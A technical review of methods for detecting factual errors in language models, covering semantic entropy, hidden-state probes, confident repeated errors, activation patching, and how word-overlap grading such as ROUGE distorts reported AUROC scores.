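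The proportions vary with the test as well as the model. Tong and colleagues sorted errors into four types using extra questions and repeated answers. Wrong knowledge, meaning that the model consistently favoured a false association or calculation, accounted for 5% of errors in ScientistQA and 48% in TriviaQA. They warn that the sorting rules differ between benchmarks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. If 48% of errors behaved like associated errors, the two probes' average would drop from 0.89 to 0.82 with no change in either probe.

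A single-fact completion is also a narrow test. The probes use the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, so they miss anything that appears only once the model starts to answer. Other experiments have found internal signals at that stage that go beyond recall.

Tong and colleagues also found strong associations behind both right and wrong answers. When a model described the two scientists separately, it mentioned a key phrase from the question more often for the one whose profile contained it, by 34 percentage points where it had answered wrongly and 32 where it had answered correctly. The strength of an association therefore doesn't show whether the answer is correct. They get further by removing the phrase that most affects the model's choice and observing how the answer changes. A model that was wrong often switches to the right candidate, while one that was right tends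 to become unsure between the two.

A classifier that uses these changes had an AUROC of 0.91 on ScientistQA questions where Llama 3.1 8B knew the deciding facts, compared with 0.73 for the best method based on hidden states and 0.52 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 on the full set, which includes questions where the model lacked the facts. The method runs the model many times per question, although versions that need less computation did nearly as well. It also needs a rival answer for comparison. ScientistQA questions provide one because they offer a choice between two scientists, but for open-ended questions in two of the other benchmarks, another language model had to generate it.

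## Confident and repeatable wrong answers

Asking a model the same question several times is a good way to catch guesses, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it much more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

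The model first answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Another language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

p is a group's share of the probability, and the logarithm is natural. The standard version computes p from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group, which works about as well and needs no access to the model's internals.

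Suppose the ten answers split 6, 3 and 1. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum entropy, 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), while ten identical answers give 0, whether they are true or false.

The grouping step can also make mistakes. Llama 2 sometimes gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different, so the method flagged a correct answer.

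Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality", and they did not design it to catch errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, lies told in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning.

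In their main test, Farquhar and colleagues used five datasets and six models and counted all wrong answers as errors, including the kinds semantic entropy was not meant to catch. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a probe on hidden states. They infer that arbitrary errors are a main kind of error, since the probe could in principle have caught the other kinds and still did worse. I would put little weight on this inference because the probe had only 400 training examples per dataset, so it may have been a poor detector of every kind of error.

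### Errors that the model repeats

Simple arithmetic limits how well semantic entropy can do on repeated errors. If all ten answers share one wrong meaning, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. No correct answer can score lower, so the error can at best tie with correct answers that also have zero entropy. Ties count half, which gives

AUROC on repeated errors = ½ × (share of correct answers with zero entropy)

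This is never above 0.5.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well other detectors do on such errors. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sampled 15 more. A wrong answer counted as repeated if all 15 samples meant the same thing. The table averages the detectors' AUROCs over four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science).

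| Detector | Errors that repeat | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model's probe | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy is slightly above 0.5 in two of the eight cases, presumably because Tan and colleagues computed it from ten samples but used fifteen to label the errors.

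Every detector does worse on repeated errors, but the probes stay well above chance. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, which helped, since Cheang and colleagues found that a single probe trained on mixed errors does worse.

The last row adds a second language model, which takes the question and the first model's answer as input. A probe on the second model's hidden states gives another score, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. This helps because models seldom share their repeated errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made the same error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error only 9.6% of the time.

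In one test, Qwen2.5-72B read answers written by the 7B version. The best weighting gave no weight to the 7B model's hidden states, and AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.869. The larger model's hidden states don't record how the smaller one arrived at its answers, so the gain probably comes from the larger model's better knowledge of the subject.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that vary became much rarer as models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The mixture rule from the previous section gives semantic entropy an AUROC of about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors repeat, and 0.67 if half do. A detector based on disagreement can therefore get worse as the model improves.

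In a medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for benchmark performance. This is only loose evidence that models repeat wrong answers, because consistency across related prompts is different from giving the same answer ten times.

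### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can repeat an error because it has learned a false association, but it can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025) collected errors of the second kind. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) extended that work with more prompts and a new measure. Both studies tested versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

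To test whether a model knows an answer, the researchers show it three example questions with answers and then ask the question six times, once taking the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference exactly. In the later study, the models knew 65% to 67% of the TriviaQA answers and 31% to 35% of the Natural Questions answers. For nearly all the other questions, none of the six replies was correct.

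They then ask the known questions again with different introductions. One is a child's request for help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The later study adds other introductions, including plain instructions to be accurate. Between 4% and 14% of the known answers became wrong, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

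Instructions to be accurate produced nearly as many errors as the Alice and Bob story (5.3% versus 6.2% for Llama on TriviaQA), so the pressure in the story explains little. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the changes.

Simhi and colleagues checked the knowledge labels by steering the model's internal states from their average for wrong answers towards their average for correct ones, which should sometimes bring out a fact the model has. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the labels as a group, though steering left most of the errors on known questions uncorrected.

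### How many of these errors are confident

Both studies use three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they pick the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes, counting both wrong answers classed as certain and correct answers classed as uncertain. They use equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which makes the cut-off stricter than it would be with the natural mix.

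In the first study, 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions were classed as certain. In the second, 9% to 43% were. The table gives the second study's results for Mistral 7B before and after it was trained as a chat model.

| Mistral 7B | First-token probability | Gap to next token | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, TriviaQA | 18% | 18% | 11% |
| Base model, Natural Questions | 40% | 42% | 20% |
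| Chat model, TriviaQA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| Chat model, Natural Questions | 29% | 27% | 31% |

These are the errors that a detector using the best cut-off misses, so if they make up 42% of all errors, the detector catches 58%. They are a much smaller share of known questions. Under the new prompts, the base model gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, so roughly 2% to 4% of known questions led to a confident error.

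What counts as "certain" also depends on each model's cut-off. In the first study, Simhi and colleagues print an example in which Gemma's answer has a first-token probability of only 0.31. Probabilities are much higher for chat models. About 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Two of the six printed examples look like correct answers marked wrong. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. That is the standard term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Gemma's chat version named Molly Parker when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker had the role in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the original series. The other four are real errors, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher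 of a Harry Potter book.

Simhi and colleagues filtered out synonyms and near matches, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. When they checked 40 randomly chosen errors in the later study, only one turned out to be a correct answer. But such filters miss a second valid answer to a question, and models are likely to be confident about valid answers. Mislabelled answers could therefore be much more common among the confident errors than in a random sample.

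Both studies compare the errors that different prompts produce to show that confident errors are more than noise. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, against 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The least confident errors also overlapped more than random ones, though less than the confident ones. A simple explanation is that a model's certainty depends largely on the question, so the same questions rank as most or least certain under every prompt. The overlap shows that these errors are repeatable, but not that they have a different cause from other errors.

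### Detectors on the confident errors

*HACK* proposes a measure called the CM-Score, for "certainty misalignment":

CM-Score = (confident errors on known questions that the method stops) / (all such errors)

The CM-Score is the detection rate on one subset of errors. A strict version counts only errors that all three certainty measures classify as certain, and a flexible version counts those that at least one does. The score has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, and Simhi and colleagues also report accuracy on correct answers.

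In a comparison on six models, prompts that tell the model to reflect on its answer had the lowest CM-Scores. Certainty-based methods scored next lowest, although they were good at stopping errors in general. A probe on the hidden states of layer 15 did better and was almost as good on confident errors as on errors in general. The same probe did best when 65% of its training examples were confident errors, but it beat the existing methods by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The November 2025 version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi and colleagues, also adds a probe that outperforms existing methods on confident errors.

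Certainty-based methods did poorly partly because the experimenters selected the errors for high certainty. The probe's result is more informative because it means that hidden states contain some information about these errors that the model's output probabilities do not.

### Adding a probe to entropy

In March 2026, Phillips and colleagues tested whether selective answering becomes safer with a probe that reads the hidden states of the prompt and predicts whether the model will answer correctly, without seeing the answer. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and two sets of biomedical questions. A two-input logistic regression combines the probe's prediction with one of three uncertainty scores: the token probabilities of the answer, semantic entropy, or a low-compute probe's estimate of semantic entropy.

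On TriviaQA, the better signal depended on the model. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral (0.82 against 0.75), the probe did better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), and they tied for Gemma at 0.75. For Qwen, many answers, both correct and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, but the probe gave them widely different scores.

Wrong answers with zero entropy limit how far an entropy threshold can reduce the error rate. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that shows any answers shows all 600, so 10% of the answers shown are wrong. No threshold on entropy alone can reduce the error rate to 5%. Adding a second score can, if it ranks the 60 wrong answers as riskier than most of the 540 correct ones.

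For Ministral on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the entropy-based scores could not get the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer, but the scores that combined entropy with the probe could. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe improved AUROC and AUPRC on all three datasets. In most cases, it also improved the risk-coverage trade-off and brought the actual risk closer to the target. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the actual risk closer to the target.

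Phillips and colleagues say the gains need no computation beyond a single pass through the model. That is true of token probabilities and the probe, but semantic entropy requires sampling several answers.

### Reporting confident errors separately

A test should report results for confident errors separately, along with their share of all errors. It is best to identify these errors with a measure that the detector doesn't use. It also helps to compare them with equally confident correct answers. Among answers with zero semantic entropy, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so a detector that scores higher is using information that repeated sampling can't provide.

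In the earlier example, a detector flags 140 of 200 wrong answers. Suppose the model repeats 60 of the 200 errors and varies the other 140. One detector might flag 126 of the varying errors and 14 of the repeated ones, while another flags 98 and 42. Both have a detection rate of 70%. If a larger model makes half as many varying errors and just as many repeated ones, and each detector still flags the same share of each kind, the first detector's rate falls to 59% and the second's stays at 70%.

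## Signals that come from the answer itself

The best probe that Cheang and colleagues tested on associated errors scored only 0.69, but it used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Several studies have found signals of correctness after the answer begins, and they are the best evidence that hidden states reflect more than factual recall.

### Separating the question from the answer

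In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on twelve open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. For example, if a model answers a question about the capital of South Carolina with "It is Columbia, a hub for government", GPT-4o picks out "capital" and "South Carolina" in the question and "Columbia" in the answer as the key tokens. The main probe takes the hidden state at "Columbia" as input.

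They mainly use attention knockout on the key question tokens, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If the probe's prediction about the answer then changes, it depended on information from the question, and they call the answer question-anchored. Otherwise, they call it answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens affected the probe's predictions much less.

This step only sorts the answers, so Luo and colleagues ran two more tests to check whether the groups differ. In the first, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. The original answer is then probably wrong, so a probe that compares the answer with the question should change its prediction. The prediction changed far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In the second test, they deleted the question and ran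 the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed a lot for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

Question-anchored answers were correct more often and concerned better-known subjects. The models also claimed more often that they could answer those questions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly uses the flow of information from question to answer when a model has stored the fact, and otherwise uses patterns in the answer.

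### What an answer shows without its question

The answer "It is Columbia" is true or false only in relation to a question, so a probe that gives the same verdict without the question can't be checking whether the answer is right. It may be picking up a side effect of guessing, such as a vague phrase or an unlikely name. That can still help to find errors, but it is closer to detecting guessing than detecting falsehood. A classifier that uses only the text of the answer might do as well, but Luo and colleagues compare their detectors only with methods that use the model's internal signals.

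The question-anchored signal is more promising because a test of correctness has to use the question, but a simpler account also fits the results. Cutting off the question may always push the probe towards "wrong", because a model without access to the question is in much the same state as one that lacks the fact. Every answer that the probe had classified as correct would then flip and count as question-anchored, and every answer it had classified as wrong would count as answer-anchored. Question-anchored answers would be more accurate only because the probe had already classified them as correct. The swapping test doesn't rule this out, since a correct answer that the probe had misclassified as wrong would probably stay "wrong" after the swap. Splitting each group by the probe's original verdict would show whether this account is right.

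### Two detectors built on the distinction

Another probe predicts from the unmodified hidden states whether an answer is question-anchored, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 on three of the models. Luo and colleagues use the probability it estimates, π, in two detectors.

Mixture-of-Probes trains one probe on each group and combines their scores:

p = π · p_Q + (1 − π) · p_A

Pathway Reweighting changes the attention from the key answer tokens to the key question tokens before the probe reads the hidden state. It multiplies each of these attention weights by 1 + s, where

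s = π · α_Q − (1 − π) · α_A

The two α values are positive numbers learned in training, so the detector strengthens the link to the question for answers that seem question-anchored and weakens it for the others. The change applies only during detection and does not alter the model's answers.

| AUROC on Llama 3 8B | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own answer | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
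| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Mixture-of-Probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Pathway Reweighting | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Across the six base models and four datasets, Mixture-of-Probes beat the ordinary probe by 0.03 on average and Pathway Reweighting beat it by 0.05. The largest gain was 0.12, on a model with 1 billion parameters, while Pathway Reweighting gained 0.03 to 0.04 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The sorting matters, since the AUROC on PopQA fell to 0.76 when Luo and colleagues chose between the two specialised probes at random, and combining two ordinary probes gave almost no gain. But the sorting would also help under the simpler account, because it would let the detector recheck answers that the ordinary probe had classified as correct.

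### Checking an answer after writing it

If a model always writes its most probable answer, a confidence score computed from the same probabilities can't rank another answer higher. Suppose the model gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40% as the capital of Australia, and writes "Sydney". Sydney's score may be low, which is a useful warning, but it will still be higher than Canberra's.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from neuroscience between first-order and second-order confidence signals. A first-order signal is the signal that produced the choice. A second-order signal comes from a partly separate evaluation, so it can disagree with the choice. They compare this to human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

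To look for a second-order signal, they had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each question with its own answer, asked it to judge the answer with Y or N, and let it answer again. Their probe reads the hidden state at the newline right after the answer. That state can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction to check, which comes later.

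Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. When it checked its answers, it confirmed 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. The check therefore has a detection rate of 32% and a false alarm rate of 2%, which gives a precision of about 84% by the earlier formula. Answering again raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's stated confidence did (0.74), and the probe on the newline after the answer did much better (0.96). So the hidden state at that point contains an assessment that the token probabilities do not capture.

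Over all answers, the newline probe predicted Gemma's own verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, but Gemma accepts two thirds of the errors as correct. The probe's score correlated with actual correctness at only 0.46, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Token probabilities alone reached 0.76 on the same answers. A probe trained on correctness instead of the verdict might do better.

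The signal reflects more than how hard the question is. Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it. After they controlled for this estimate, the newline score still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer, raising AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958. They also report that the weights of the verdict probe are almost perpendicular to those of a probe for this reliability. This is weak evidence that the two probes measure different things, because two lists of thousands of weights are usually close to perpendicular, and the probes' scores can be correlated even when their weights are perpendicular.

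The newline probe also predicted, with some success, which errors Gemma could fix. Of the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third became correct. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and the other outward signals were at chance.

Gemma was better at rejecting errors that it had not made itself. On 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of answers from an unrelated subject. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, and the 59% covers only the ones it got wrong. Still, the results suggest that a model judges answers best when it has the right answer stored, which is when a detector is least needed.

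### Testing the signal by activation patching

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the state at the newline affects the verdict. They applied the corrupt-and-restore method of causal tracing to 1,000 questions. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, so that Gemma no longer had access to the answer it was checking. They measured how well its verdicts separated correct from wrong answers with d′, which is zero when both kinds of answer get the same verdicts equally often. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09.

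They then restored one hidden state at a time from the normal run. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered practically all of it. Restoring either of two later positions in the prompt had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there.

In the opposite test, they replaced only the state at the newline with an average, which did not impair Gemma's checking. Removing the last answer token reduced d′ to 0.82 at layer 27, and removing both reduced it to 0.31. The newline can carry the evaluation, but the answer token holds a copy. A detector could use either, though the answer token mixes the evaluation with the answer's content.

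In the same test on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, hiding the answer only lowered d′ from 1.44 to 0.83. The model kept more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors, probably because the question alone indicates how likely an error is.

### Correctness from the first token

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, read the hidden state much earlier, at the first token of the output. They trained classifiers to predict whether six chat models had answered TriviaQA questions correctly, and reported an accuracy of about 75%. That figure has to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

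| TriviaQA | Accuracy of always predicting the common outcome | Accuracy from the hidden state | AUROC from the hidden state | AUROC from the stored-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 67.9% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 70.2% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
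| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The gain is large for the Qwen models and small for Llama 3 and Gemma. For Llama 3, asking the model how confident it was in its answer reached an accuracy of 78.9% and an AUROC of 0.78, which was better than using the hidden state. The hidden state at the first token can't reflect an evaluation of the finished answer, so its signal must come mostly from the question.

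The stored-knowledge score, in the last column, measures how much the feed-forward steps, which supply stored facts, change the model's predicted next token. It does not measure whether those facts are true. Yet it predicted correctness better than the hidden state did on five of the six models, though it was close to chance on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. So for trivia questions, much of what a classifier can learn at the first token may be the extent to which the model is drawing on stored knowledge, as Cheang and colleagues would expect.

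### Recall or correctness

None of these three studies separates recalled falsehoods from guesses. Luo and colleagues sort answers by what the probe depends on, which is not the same as what the model depended on when it answered. Kumaran and colleagues sort errors by whether the model rejects them, and Liu, Jain and colleagues sort answers only by correctness.

High overall scores can't fill this gap, because of the mixture rule. If 16% of errors were associated, as for LLaMA in Cheang and colleagues' test, a detector that ranked all the other errors perfectly would need an AUROC of only 0.63 on the associated ones to score 0.94 overall. If it scored 0.97 on the others, it would need 0.78 on the associated ones. The best result in Luo and colleagues' table is therefore compatible with either reading.

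Comparing several answers to the same question is a better test, because the subject's fame and the question's difficulty are the same for each answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) does this with a linear classifier on the hidden states of question-answer pairs. In three models, the classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score based on the models' outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer by hand. In some cases the classifier ranked it first although the model almost never produced it. This is hard to explain as a trace of factual recall, since the model had failed to recall the fact. It is the strongest evidence for a signal of correctness. It shows that a model can recognise a truth it has stored, but provides little evidence about whether a model can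 recognise a falsehood when it has stored no competing truth.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, one claim at a time. They then applied a probe that they had trained on ordinary true and false statements. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe mostly classed the new falsehood as true and the real fact as false, in line with what the model had learned.

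A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods, did better. Each of 20 false and 20 true claims implanted in Llama 3.1 8B was tested with a probe trained on the others. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. Hidden states may therefore reveal a falsehood only when it clashes with other things the model has learned. Some of the success may also come from quirks of the synthetic documents, although the implanted true claims are a control for this.

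These probes were applied to statements that the researchers supplied, so an experiment to determine whether a probe detects factual recall or correctness would have to use the model's own answers. Researchers could implant equally plausible true and false facts in a model, ask it questions about them, and apply a probe trained only on ordinary questions to the newline after each answer. The probe should score about 0.5 at separating the implanted falsehoods from the implanted truths if it detects factual recall, and well above 0.5 if it detects correctness, at least where the model had learned the real fact before the false one.

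A simpler experiment would repeat Cheang and colleagues' test on their 12,293 prompts, but apply the probe at the end of the answer as well as the end of the prompt. It should compare the associated errors only with correct answers that depend on the name just as strongly, since the original comparison gave the probe an easy clue. An AUROC that stays near or below 0.69 after the answer would support the factual-recall explanation. A rise towards the 0.93 that the probe reached on unassociated errors would mean that the model's later evaluation adds information about truth. The closest existing evidence is Tan and colleagues' finding that detectors did poorly on errors the model repeated every time, but a model may repeat an error without recalling it.

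## Word-overlap grading of short answers

Every AUROC depends on labels that separate wrong answers from correct ones, and bad labels can make a poor detector look good. To label a short factual answer, researchers usually compare it with a reference answer from the dataset. The strictest method is exact match, which accepts only the reference text. Word overlap gives credit for shared words and accepts an answer whose score reaches a threshold. A model judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. People can do the same job. (For long texts with many claims, evaluators often check each claim by web search instead.)

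*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier studies. Five used ROUGE (a word-overlap score), five used a model judge, and only two relied on people.

### How ROUGE scores an answer

ROUGE is a family of scores designed for evaluating summaries. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has m words, the answer n words and the reference r words, then

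ROUGE-L = 2m / (n + r)

In an invented example, the question asks when a bridge opened and the reference is "12 March 1921".

| Answer | Is it true? | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "March 12th, 1921" | Yes | 0.67 | Correct | Correct |
| "12 March 1912" | No | 0.67 | Correct | Correct |
| "The bridge opened to traffic on the morning of 12 March 1921" | Yes | 0.40 | Wrong | Correct |
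| "The bridge opened to traffic on 12 March 1921, after four years of work and a long delay caused by flooding" | Yes | 0.25 | Wrong | Wrong |

The first two answers have the same score, although one is true and the other false, so no threshold can separate them. The last two lose marks only for their length. When an answer contains the whole reference, its score reaches a threshold t only if

n ≤ r(2/t − 1)

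At a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, an answer can be marked correct only if it is at most three times as long as the reference. If the reference is a single word, such as a year, any answer longer than three words is marked wrong, even if it contains that word. At a threshold of 0.3, the limit for a one-word reference is five words.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports real cases in which the correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores only 0.15 against the reference "1813", while the incorrect answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes".

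### Checking the labels against people

That study, from August 2025, compared ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 with a model judge, GPT-4o mini. The researchers took 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, and deliberately included many on which the two methods disagreed. Three people labelled each answer and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

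The study reports rates rather than counts, but only one set of counts gives those rates, and in it people judged 70 of the 200 answers wrong.

| | Answers marked wrong | Of these, wrong according to people | Precision | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.142 |
| Model judge | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

Both methods missed only three of the wrong answers. They differed on the 130 answers that people judged correct, of which ROUGE-L marked 100 wrong and the judge 24. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing errors, which is the reverse of its own table.)

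Because the sample over-represents disagreements, ROUGE-L's precision on ordinary answers should be higher than 0.401. The study's accuracy figures give a rough upper limit. With a plain prompt, Mistral got 7.8% of NQ-Open right according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge, so ROUGE-L marked 92.2% of answers wrong and the judge marked 61.0% wrong. If the judge were always right, ROUGE-L's precision could be at most 61.0/92.2, or about 0.66.

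### Rescoring existing detectors

The table shows the AUROCs of existing detectors under both sets of labels, on NQ-Open with a plain prompt. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how widely hidden states are spread.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
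| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral. It expresses the drop of 0.268 as a percentage of the lower score, but the drop is 31.5% of the ROUGE-L score. Put more clearly, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Perplexity's score barely changed with Llama, and semantic entropy's was fairly stable with both models.

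For Mistral, the ROUGE-L and judge-based AUROCs had a correlation of 0.55 across detectors and datasets, so the ROUGE-L results account for only about 30% of the variation in the judge-based ones. The study does not give this correlation for Llama.

The perplexity detector's AUROC of 0.852 probably comes from treating low perplexity as the sign of a hallucination, the opposite of its normal use. Mistral's perplexity tends to be lower for longer answers (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong. None of the 216 AUROCs in the study's full tables is below 0.5, although several detectors are close to chance, which suggests that the researchers reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. Reversing a score this way has the problem described earlier for Cherif's detectors.

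### Answer length

Under ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone beat every detector in the table on both models. A wordy answer gets a low overlap score and a high length score whether or not it is true, so length agrees with the labels without measuring correctness.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this kind of error is worse than random mislabelling. For label errors that are unrelated to the detector's score, their result simplifies to

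measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.71. Every detector's advantage over chance shrinks by the same factor, so the detectors' ranking stays the same on a large enough test. Random errors can't raise a detector's AUROC above its true value. Errors that depend on length can raise it if the detector's score also depends on length, and they help some detectors more than others.

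Many detectors depend on answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. It also tests the effect of repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changes their length but not their truth. On NQ-Open, one repetition raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964.

Length carries some information about correctness because wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 under the judge's labels, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

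Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern with other labelling methods. They tested eight uncertainty methods under seven labelling methods. Length baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but came last when the labels came from model judges. On 450 answers, each rated by four people, the model judges agreed best with the raters, followed by a rule that accepts any answer containing all the reference's words in order. That rule doesn't penalise length, but a model can pass it by listing several candidate answers.

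Because there are so many labelling methods, a researcher can pick the one that makes a particular detector look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately did this for a score based on the least probable token in the answer. The score was among the top three methods in 12.5% of tests under their reference labels, and in 50% when they chose the most favourable labels.

### Grading in 2026

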